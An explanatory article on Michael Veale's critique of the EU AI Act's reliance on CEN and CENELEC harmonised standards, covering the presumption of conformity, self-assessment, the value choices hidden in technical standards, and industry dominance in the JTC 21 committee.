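# Michael Veale's critique of leaving AI Act rules to European standards bodies

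## How a voluntary standard becomes the working rule

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's legislature adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a few practices and puts its fullest requirements on high-risk systems, meaning AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or that is meant for a listed area, such as hiring, education or policing. The provider, who develops such a system and sells it under their own name, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, design it so that people can oversee it, and ensure that it is accurate enough for its purpose. The Act sets these requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC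 (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation), draft the standards. Their members are national standards bodies.

Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, has criticised this arrangement since the summer of 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. He first made the case in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, written with Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a professor at Radboud University. The paper covers the whole proposal, including its bans and its rules on deepfakes. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) approve of parts of it, such as the grading of duties by risk, but are more critical of the rules on high-risk systems. They write that standardisation is "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will ...", and that the bodies that do it have no experience of fundamental rights.

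### The New Legislative Framework

The Commission borrowed this division of labour, and much of the AI Act's wording, from the New Legislative Framework, a model that the EU has used for product safety since 1985 (at first under the name New Approach). In that model, a law sets the general "essential requirements" that a product has to meet, and standards supply the technical detail. The detail can be very fine. For example, the EU's law on toys has separate standards for trampolines, children's chemistry sets and "olfactory board games".

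The model also rests on the view that the manufacturer should carry out the conformity assessment, the check before sale that the product meets the essential requirements, because it knows the design and production process best. For medicines, a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency makes its own assessment before anyone may sell the product. The Commission chose to regulate AI under the model used for lifts and toys.

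This is why the authors call CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the draft, although the draft never names them. The proposal referred only to harmonised standards, which are European standards that a standards body drafts at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A separate regulation from 2012 lists the three European standardisation organisations that write them: CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. By June 2021, Commission presentations indicated that the AI work would go to CEN and CENELEC rather than ETSI.

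### From legal requirement to CE mark

The process starts with an essential requirement in the Act. Article 10, for instance, requires training data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors, but it gives no figure or test for any of these. The Commission therefore asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on the quality of datasets. Its request covers ten subjects, including this one, human oversight, logging and cybersecurity.

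JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) describe the procedure in a guide to the Act's standards. Experts from the national standards bodies write a draft, without pay from CEN or CENELEC, and must reach consensus on it. The national bodies comment and then vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the text, usually for sale. The standard gains legal effect under the Act only if the Commission then compares the text with the law, finds that it fits and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission published the first such reference for an AI Act standard, one on quality management, in October 2026.

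Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, systems that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities and courts presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider must still carry out a conformity assessment, and for most high-risk systems in the listed areas it does so alone, under a procedure the Act calls internal control. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system, which may circulate in every Member State.

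The European Commission says that its officials attend JTC 21's meetings without drafting anything, and that it reviews the substance of each finished standard before citing it. This is a fair answer to the concern that private bodies are legislating unsupervised, but it doesn't rebut the critique's main claim, which is about where the content comes from. The Commission can refuse a standard and, in some circumstances, adopt technical rules of its own (common specifications), but CEN and CENELEC normally write the standards.

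### Why providers follow standards they may ignore

A provider does not have to use a harmonised standard and may instead build to its own interpretation of the essential requirements. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that this is the law but think it means little in practice. They cite the legal scholar Harm Schepel, who called the Commission's insistence on voluntariness "pure fiction".

Firms follow the standard partly to save money. A copy costs a few hundred euros, much less than paying lawyers and engineers to work out from scratch what "sufficiently representative" means for one product. Following the standard is also safer, because the firm is then presumed to comply and does not have to defend its own reading of the Act. And the requirements are often too vague to apply directly. Article 9 requires the risk that remains in a system to be "acceptable", and Pouget and colleagues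 put "acceptable to whom?" first among the questions that a standard could settle. Even a provider that would rather not follow the standard may therefore consult it to find out what compliance involves.

Article 9(3) of the 2021 draft required providers to take account of the state of the art in risk management, expressly including harmonised standards. On the authors' reading, even a firm that interpreted the law for itself would have had to obtain the relevant standards and take them into account. The final Act has no such express instruction, and Article 8(1) refers only to "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The practical difference may be small, because a text that experts from across Europe have agreed on is an obvious place to look for the state of the art.

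This argument rests on legal scholarship and experience with other products. Nobody can yet check it against the conduct of AI providers, because the duties for the listed areas do not apply until 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that they were postponed by 16 months. Pouget and colleagues give more weight to providers' freedom to depart from the standards. They point out that a provider may work from books, industry guides or legal opinions, which may appear sooner than the official standard and fit a particular situation better. This could appeal to a large company with its own legal department. But the Commission itself promotes cited standards as a clear path to compliance that lowers the risk of legal challenge and helps firms compete. If it is right, most firms will follow the standards, which is enough for Veale's argument to hold.

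### One product, two routes

Suppose a firm sells employers software that ranks job applicants by predicted suitability. Recruitment falls within one of the Act's listed high-risk areas, so the software is a high-risk system.

On one route, the firm buys the relevant standards, assuming the Commission has cited them by then. The standard on datasets might specify which groups the firm must compare in its training data and how to record the comparison. The firm would then run the comparison and write up the result in the prescribed form, without having to ask whether it was the right comparison to make.

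On the other route, the firm starts from the words of Article 10. Suppose it holds ten years of hiring decisions from client companies, mostly from two countries and mostly about men. It has to decide whether the data should represent the people who apply for such jobs now or everyone who could do them, and whether the data is sufficiently representative of that group. To find out whether the ranking puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage, the firm would probably want data on ethnicity. Article 4a, which the legislature added to the Act in July 2026 and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, allows a provider of high-risk AI to use such data only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The firm has to settle each of these points and write down its reasons, without the backing of an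 official text.

On either route, the firm then assesses itself through the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. It verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The firm enters the software in an EU database and applies the CE mark. The mark looks the same on both routes, so an employer could not tell from it which one the firm took. The mark also does not mean that anyone outside the firm has looked at the ranking.

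### What the presumption protects against

The difference matters when a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products after they go on sale, investigates the software. According to the Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to disprove conformity. A firm that followed the standard can answer with the standard and its records, while a firm that relied on its own interpretation has to persuade the authority that its idea of representative data was sound.

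The protection is limited, because an authority with good enough evidence can rebut the presumption, and the presumption covers only what the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a firm that follows the quality management standard gains no presumption about its training data. The presumption also does not help against claims under other laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination in hiring. Even if a high-risk system complies fully with the Act, an authority that finds it to be a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must, under Article 82, require the provider or another firm responsible for the system to deal with the risk.

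Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention that these authorities can demand information, impose penalties, withdraw a product from the market and oblige online intermediaries to stop offering it. It is uncertain whether the authorities will use these powers. The Commission estimated that enforcing the entire draft would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff at Member State level, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought dangerously optimistic. They also objected that the draft gave people affected by a system no right to complain to an authority. Article 85 of the final Act does provide for complaints, so a rejected applicant can at least bring the software to an authority's notice. But an authority with few staff still has to choose its cases, and it has less reason to choose one in which it carries the burden of proof.

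### Self-assessment and the notified bodies

In some product sectors an outside organisation, which the EU calls a notified body, has to approve the manufacturer's assessment. Most are private certification firms, and the manufacturer chooses which one to use. They range from the German and Austrian TÜV groups, with thousands of employees, to the Dutch Liftinstituut, which certifies lifts.

The 2021 draft contained pages of rules on notified bodies for AI, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed that these bodies would have almost nothing to do. Providers in the listed areas could assess their own systems, except in biometrics, which at first meant systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Even there, a provider could assess itself once harmonised standards or common specifications covered its system. Because the Commission hoped to have standards ready before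 the Act applied, they predicted that notified bodies specific to the AI Act might never be needed. They saw a loss beyond inspection, since certification firms also explain rules to the companies they audit and tell regulators and standard-setters how those rules work in practice.

Article 43 of the final Act keeps this design nearly intact. Its first paragraph, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, lets a biometrics provider that has applied harmonised standards choose between internal control and a notified body. The provider must use a notified body if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist, or if it has not applied the standard in full. The second paragraph requires internal control for the other seven listed areas, including hiring. Neither paragraph changed in July 2026.

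The amendment rewrote the third paragraph, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These products are assessed under their own sector's law, and some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may now use that option only if it has also applied standards, or common specifications, that cover all of the AI Act's essential requirements.

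It is therefore too early to judge the prediction about notified bodies. A biometrics provider can do without one only once there are cited standards on matters such as data, oversight and accuracy, and the quality management standard is not enough. But the duties start only in December 2027, so there is still time for more standards. The legislature also still expects notified bodies to have work. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office oversees outside assessment of certain systems, including some that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission must entrust that work to notified bodies. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can also require outside assessment in the other listed areas, which would cover the hiring software.

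### Why national law may not be able to repair a weak standard

A Member State often could not tighten the rules on its own territory if the standard on datasets turned out to be weak, according to the pre-emption argument in the 2021 article. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is meant to remove obstacles to trade between Member States. When such a law fully harmonises a field, Member States must set aside national rules that conflict with it and accept compliant products on their markets.

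Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius are definite that the draft fully harmonised the sale of all AI systems, including the many on which it placed no duties. A country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market would have to rely on narrow treaty exceptions and obtain the Commission's approval. The same goes for the ranking software. A national law requiring stricter tests of the training data before sale would conflict with the free movement that comes with the CE mark, and in practice the European standard would set the level everywhere.

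Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius say they are unsure whether the draft AI Act would override national rules on the use of AI systems. There are few precedents, because earlier laws on the New Legislative Framework model placed no duties on users after installation or first use. The draft's opening article announced harmonised rules for "use" as well as sale, which suggests a wide reach. On a narrower reading, the draft harmonised only transparency duties and left other questions of use to the Member States. The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly narrow reading in *Philip Morris*, when tobacco companies challenged a directive that left states room for stricter packaging rules. But that directive stated that it harmonised only "certain aspects" of packaging and labelling, and the AI draft had no comparable wording for its whole scope. It preserved other national duties only for users of high-risk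 systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius could not say, for instance, whether France would have to disapply its existing transparency rules for public-sector algorithms. They add that even if the Act left room for national limits on use, companies could challenge those limits under the EU's free-movement rules.

The final Act settles part of this, and more of it for employment than for most areas. Article 1 still includes "use" among the things it harmonises, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). However, Article 2(11) allows Member States to keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers where employers use AI, and it allows collective agreements that do the same. A country could perhaps rely on this to restrict what an employer does with a ranking, although the provision refers to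 workers and an applicant does not yet have the job. It would be much harder to use the provision to make the vendor, whose duties the European standards fill in, meet a stricter test before sale.

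## The value choices inside a technical standard

A Member State can seldom demand more of a vendor than the European standards do, so the content of those standards matters a great deal. After Veale first criticised the Commission's proposal, people often asked him for examples of the value judgements a standards body would have to make. He answered with a short note, *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, which goes through the proposal article by article. The articles he picked kept the same subjects and numbers in the final Act.

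### What the articles leave open

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks its system poses. The Commission had listed the rights it expected the Act to protect, including human dignity, privacy, a fair trial, working conditions and environmental quality. Veale asks whether a standard would require providers to check for risks to all of these, require checks for only some, or let each provider decide. He also asks whose risks providers must consider. The proposal did not specify whether they should consider groups as well as individuals, and a standard that included groups would also need a method for identifying them.

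Standards bodies also have to choose which kinds of harm to address. Veale distinguishes allocative harms, such as losing a job or a loan, from representational harms, such as when a system stereotypes people or misreads their dialect. Software that misreads job applicants' dialect causes representational harm even if none of them would have got the job. At work, employees who know that a system scores them may start working for the score. If a standard defined such effects as outside the system, providers would not have to look for them. Someone must also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

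Veale defends the proposal's demand for datasets "free of errors", which critics had mocked, because a recital explained that this meant free of errors in view of the system's purpose. He thinks that bias, the most visible problem in Article 10, is not the central one. Bias does involve value choices, because a test for it can be shallow, follow the legal definition of discrimination, or look at combinations of characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity together. But the article also requires providers to formulate "relevant assumptions" about what their data measure, which Veale calls inherently political. For example, grades stand in for achievement, and records of past crimes contain only the crimes that somebody observed. A vendor of hiring software may assume that the people its clients hired in the past were the suitable ones. A standard would have to settle how much evidence such an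 assumption needs, and whether the vendor, the employer, the applicants or researchers should judge its relevance.

Veale also finds a conflict in the seemingly technical subject of logging. To find out whether a system harms something as broad as the right to good administration, a public body would have to record a great deal about how its officials deal with citizens. Extensive logging requirements could give providers a legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale, while minimal requirements would leave little to check.

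Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system and interpret its output. Veale asks how low the system's confidence must be before it warns them: "Is a confidence level of 80% enough to warrant a red warning?" If the standards body picks a figure, it decides how many doubtful rankings a recruiter will see without a warning. If it leaves the figure to providers, Veale writes, it is "not really placing a standard on the market at all". Someone must also choose which explanation to show the recruiter when two are equally plausible.

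Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare. Veale asks whether any declared level would be too low. He expected the word "accuracy" to be replaced by "performance", because accuracy is one particular measure, but the final Act kept it. The choice of measure matters because different errors harm different people. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one, with a system that detects shoplifters. A shop may tolerate false alarms to catch most thieves, but those alarms harm customers who stole nothing.

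### An illustration: two systems with the same accuracy

In this invented example, a vendor tests two systems on 1,000 job applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and counts how often each system correctly judges whether an applicant is suitable.

| | Group A (800) | Group B (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 760 right (95%) | 140 right (70%) | 900 right (90%) |
| System Y | 720 right (90%) | 180 right (90%) | 900 right (90%) |

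If the standard requires an overall accuracy of 90%, both systems pass. If it allows a gap of at most five percentage points between groups, Y passes but X, with a gap of 25 points, fails. Two laboratories with the same data would get the same answer under either rule, so both rules are good tests in the engineering sense. But if Y replaces X, 40 fewer people in group B and 40 more people in group A are judged wrongly. Engineers can report that trade-off, but deciding whether to make it is a question about fairness.

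The rule on gaps also has a weakness, because it doesn't distinguish between types of error. System Y makes 80 errors in group A and 20 in group B. The two groups would have equal accuracy even if all 80 errors were recommendations of unsuitable people and all 20 were rejections of suitable people. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe the same difficulty in facial recognition, where a false match can lead to a wrongful accusation and a false non-match can lock someone out of a service. They also point out that comparing the best-served and worst-served groups gives unstable results, while averaging over groups can hide one group's poor results. The instability is clear in a group of 20 applicants, where one extra error lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

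A standard also cannot require fairness on every measure, because many such measures cannot all be met at once. Gornet and Maxwell cite COMPAS, American software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Critics accused it of penalising African Americans on one measure of fairness, while its maker could show that it met another.

### Veale's dilemma

Veale's note ends with a dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. If they write one standard for all high-risk systems, he expects them to do little more than copy the Act, because the same text would have to suit a system that helps judges, one that monitors a telecoms network and a lie detector. The more specific they make the standard, the more value choices they have to make. They could leave those choices to providers, but he counts that as a value choice too, because a provider that follows the standard still gains the presumption of conformity.

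This last step is the easiest to dispute, because the legislature itself wrote "appropriate" and so had arguably already left the matter to providers. The example suggests that a standard which does the same would still shift the burden of proof to the authority. Without a standard, the vendor of system X has to persuade an authority that a 25-point gap is compatible with the Act. If a standard only told the vendor to choose a suitable measure of accuracy and record the result, the vendor could choose overall accuracy, record 90%, and leave the authority to prove that this was not good enough.

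The annex that maps a standard's clauses to the Act could offer a way out by stating that the standard covers the procedure for choosing a measure and a level, but not whether the chosen level is appropriate. The vendor would then have to defend the level without relying on the presumption of conformity. This would also make the standard less useful to vendors, who want to know what level is safe.

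### The Commission's checklist

The European Commission reviews standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission described the criteria in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that anyone can verify compliance objectively. It should also avoid interpreting the law or repeating it inappropriately.

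Read strictly, these criteria exclude everything Veale thought a standards body could do: copy the Act, fill in its meaning or leave the meaning open. A defender could correctly reply that a standard can specify a test without interpreting the law, by explaining how to measure the gap between groups and leaving somebody else to set the permitted gap. But a reproducible test doesn't help anyone decide how large that gap should be.

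In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft standards. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not specify in its reply whether the requirements were too general or too detailed. Tamponi and colleagues, who studied the work on robustness (a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs change), thought it too general. They doubted that the planned standards would provide what the Commission had asked for, which was at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

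Their comparison of two medical systems shows why a single test is hard to write. Both systems use the same broad type of neural network to find disease in images. The first detects kidney cancer, and its researchers tested it against deliberate manipulation of the images. The second looks for signs of tuberculosis, and its researchers trained it on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones as well. Neither test would have revealed the weakness that the other was designed to find. Veale had been more pessimistic. Because such methods were immature, he feared that the standard would be weak and would then keep this area weak for years.

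The Commission was firmer about the meaning of "risk". ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was a candidate for meeting the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. The Commission rejected it because its basic understanding of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's. The European drafts give an idea of the difference. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft European quality management standard, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which includes interference with people's fundamental rights. The accompanying draft on risk management is expressly not meant for risks to the organisation itself. JTC 21 kept several clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 in modified form but tied them to compliance with the Act.

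This episode supports Veale's critique because it shows how much can depend on a definition that most readers would skip. It also counts in the Commission's favour, since its officials caught the difference before any provider could use the international standard to gain a presumption of conformity.

### What the drafts decide and what they leave to providers

The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard answers some of Veale's questions. It protects groups as well as individuals, including people whom a system affects only indirectly. Under the draft, harm can be psychological, societal or economic as well as physical. The severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends on factors such as how many people it threatens, whether the harm can be undone, and whether it affects children or other especially vulnerable people. These are value choices, though few people would object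 to them.

The draft is more cautious about consultation. Under it, checking a system's risks to rights "can include" talking to affected people or to organisations that represent them. As Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, "shall" marks a requirement in a standard and "can" only a possibility. The annex on consultation is likewise "informative", meaning it offers guidance.

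Much of the draft concerns how a provider organises its decisions. It defines quality as compliance with the Act, whereas the general ISO standard on quality also covers what customers expect. Management must make a specific role responsible for approving risk controls. A provider that departs from the cited standards and common specifications, such as a maker of fall detectors using its own method, must justify its solution with objective evidence. The draft also has clauses on staff competence and resources. These are in tension with another criterion on the Commission's checklist, that requirements should concern the product and not the firm's competence or resources. JTC 21 could hardly have avoided this, since the Act requires a quality management system.

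CEN and CENELEC approved the final version, EN 18286, in 2026. It is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". That promise may prove right, because a firm that has to name who approved a decision will probably take more care over it. But a vendor with good records and clear responsibilities could still prefer system X to system Y.

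The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, comes closer to the difficult question. DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened it to public comment in September. As DIN summarises it, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This leaves the choice to providers, as long as their criteria are objective. But requiring objectivity doesn't determine how strict the criteria must be. "At most 30% of group B misjudged" is as objective as "at most 10%", and system X meets only the first.

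Bias will probably be the hardest subject. JTC 21 has already approved two documents on data quality and unwanted bias, neither of them a harmonised standard. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) find that both avoid directly addressing what bias is and how to mitigate it properly. Harmonised standards on bias and on datasets were still in preparation when they wrote. They see a dilemma much like Veale's, in which the standards may be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and values in Europe. They see one advantage for the European drafters, who can start from EU fundamental rights law and do not need worldwide agreement.

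### Measuring without deciding

Gornet and Maxwell would keep standards out of the decision altogether. They argue that nobody can use a technical standard to certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether a system violates a right depends on the context and a court has to decide it. A standard can specify how much fire a building material must withstand, but specifying a fairness threshold would mean deciding how much discrimination the law accepts. In their view, a standard should therefore not prescribe which definition of fairness applies to a given use, what score is good enough, or how much performance to give up for a fairer result. It can still define the measures, ensure that everyone computes them the same way, and set out how to assess a system's impact on rights.

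Ho-Dac (2023), a law professor who also volunteers as an expert on the French standards committee for AI, takes a more favourable view of standards. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* asks whether bringing rights and standardisation together is "nonsense or strategic alliance" and concludes that it is an alliance. Ho-Dac accepts that respect for rights depends on the case, but argues that firms need to know in advance what to do, and that standards can teach them to foresee how a system will affect people's rights. She suggests that JTC 21 consider a separate standard on assessing those effects. Like Gornet and Maxwell, however, she would leave it to the law to set the acceptable level of infringement.

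Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), whose proposal Gornet and Maxwell adopt, want standards to require "ethical disclosure by default". Vendors would have to publish results in a standard form, so that users, regulators and judges could make the ethical judgement themselves. In the example, an employer would see 95% and 70% for system X next to 90% and 90% for system Y. This improves on a single figure of 90%, but the standards body must still choose which groups and which errors vendors report. If vendors could pick from a list of measures, Gornet and Maxwell expect them to publish the flattering ones, which would gain authority from appearing in a standard.

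None of these proposals removes the legal effect that worried Veale. Gornet and Maxwell themselves expect harmonised standards will always aim to set thresholds, because they exist to signal compliance. A standard that required only measurement and disclosure would fit their argument best if the presumption of conformity covered only the measurement.

Bisconti and Galisai accept thresholds but would set them in a separate profile for each sector, while general standards would define the tests. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. This deals with Veale's complaint about using one standard for judges and telecoms networks. But the drafters of a recruitment profile would still have to agree on a figure for the permitted gap between groups.

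## Who writes the standards and who can review them

The content of a standard depends partly on who takes part in writing it. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that industrial lobbying, which is common in standards bodies, might leave parts of the AI standards quite different from the Act's own requirements. They added that consumer organisations lack the resources to follow an arcane private process. Most of the communities that AI systems affect have no experience of standardisation and may have nobody to represent them at EU level. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, already required standards bodies to encourage such groups to take part, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it unclear whether this would lead to meaningful engagement.

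In the later note on value choices, Veale more bluntly calls standards bodies "extremely unrepresentative of broader, non-technical interests" and says they are not well balanced even among technical ones. Neither text gives figures for JTC 21, which was only weeks old when the article appeared, so the evidence on its membership comes from other sources.

### How experts get in and who votes

Experts usually take part through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, which often charges a membership fee. Each national body runs a "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21, agrees a national position and sends a delegation. Experts also join JTC 21's working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers, but only the national bodies vote on the drafts.

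Companies with offices in several countries have an advantage because they can join several national bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in AI standardisation. Its *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, quotes an unnamed expert on a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalls experts from different countries defending each other's comments on behalf of one company.

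European associations can take part through a separate route. Regulation 1025/2012 provides for EU funding of four organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. Others can obtain liaison status, as Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, has done. In Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next*, a solicitor who represents Equinet in JTC 21 urges others to join. These organisations can argue and propose text, but they cannot vote.

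Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 amended the regulation in 2022 to write that limit into law. Only the national bodies can decide whether to accept a request from the Commission, which projects to start in response, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The change was aimed mainly at ETSI, the telecommunications body, where companies are direct members and can vote. In CEN and CENELEC the national bodies already held the votes, so the change took little away from the consumer groups and trade unions in JTC 21. But it meant that CEN and CENELEC could not give these groups a vote on those decisions without a new law. In January 2024 the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC asked for further changes to the regulation in *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’*.

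Reserving the vote for national bodies protects the public only if those bodies represent it. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at three that publish the membership of their AI committees. Industry makes up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4%. Two of the 89 members of the British committee, which still takes part despite Brexit, come from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members are from industry. Microsoft employees also regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but the people who take such posts tend to have the time and standing to shape that position beforehand.

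### Two counts of the same committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to it, and added some whom others had named in posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

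The European Commission gave a different figure to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, saying that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In its reply, the Commission did not say how many people answered or what share each group made up, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

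Both counts have gaps. The Commission had put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed over a quarter of them. Consultants may well advertise their role more than other members do, since they use LinkedIn to find clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that members differed in this way. The questionnaire may be skewed in the opposite direction, because a trade union representative chaired the task group and people who care about inclusiveness were perhaps more willing to fill in its form.

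The categories could explain even more of the difference. A self-employed consultant may well tick "independent", while Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants together with companies, on the grounds that their clients are unknown. Companies alone account for 38% of its sample, so if all 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the share outside industry would have been 62%. This is an extreme case, because several of the consultants worked for Deloitte or Ernst & Young, but it shows that the two results are compatible.

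Timing probably explains little. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent two months before the questionnaire, the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. It had no official statistics then either, and the members' list it could consult gives only each expert's national body.

The share of people who speak for those affected by AI matters most to Veale's charge, and only the LinkedIn count gives it separately. A total that includes officials and academics can pass 50% with very few representatives of consumers or workers. A headcount also shows little about who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of its work and at most five write the standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC narrowed the group further by giving the most delayed drafts to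 hand-picked experts, a decision that leaders of several AI standards opposed, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025).

A strong presence doesn't guarantee that industry gets its way, though the best-documented dispute suggests that it can set the starting point and slow the work down. The dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission rejected because of its notion of risk. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt it in Europe. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and also served as JTC 21's editor for the subject. Yet JTC 21 went through the text line by line and departed from it where the Act required. The argument took more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted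 the delay, though they offered no proof.

### The Commission's defence

The European Commission answers the charge of industry dominance by arguing that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards anyway. It also points to the funding and posts that other interests have, and to its own review of each finished standard.

Much of the work of writing standards requires technical expertise, such as knowing how to test a neural network, and many of the people who have it work for companies. But the argument for relying on their expertise doesn't extend to the value choices in a standard, such as how large a gap in accuracy between groups to allow.

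The EU funds four organisations to take part in standardisation, but the sums are small. On average, ANEC, which represents consumers, receives €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. This money has to cover standards of every kind, not only those on AI. The Commission reports that the four still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting all the feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

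Some of these organisations do have influence inside JTC 21. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC has led the task group on inclusiveness from the start. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important subjects for the Act. Its role offsets the influence of the largest technology companies, though hardly that of business in general. ECOS mostly just follows the work. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had improved the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts.

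The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed that the EU create or fund a central hub for civil society participation, building on what ETUC and ANEC already do to bring in specialists. The hub would help with cost and skills but would not give anyone a vote. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, go further and want the Commission to take charge of politically disputed digital standards, as reported in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

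### The legal bind

The Commission's review of standards also affects whether the arrangement is lawful. The oldest authority is *Meroni*, a 1958 case about two private bodies that ran a scrap metal levy scheme for the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner. The Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not wide discretion, because that would transfer responsibility for policy to a body that the treaties had not made responsible for it.

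In theory, harmonised standards avoid this problem. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that publish voluntary documents, so there is no public power to delegate and nothing for the EU courts to review. The EU's Court of Justice challenged that view in *Fra.bo* (2012). A private German association for the gas and water industries had withdrawn its certificate from an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings. German law presumed that certified fittings complied with national rules, and the firm could hardly sell there without a certificate. The court therefore held that the association, though private, had to follow EU rules on free movement of goods. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the court's Advocate General had taken a firmer position, wanting to extend the court's jurisdiction because public rule-making had in effect passed to private bodies.

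They argue that this creates a dilemma. If standards bodies are private and beyond review, nobody can challenge rules that companies have to follow in practice. If courts do review them because they are in effect rule-makers, that suggests the Commission has delegated rule-making power, which *Meroni* may forbid. This tension persisted for decades under the New Legislative Framework, while its standards dealt mainly with safety. Even safety standards involve value choices, such as how much risk is acceptable, but the authors thought that adding fundamental rights "might plant a constitutional bomb" under the whole model.

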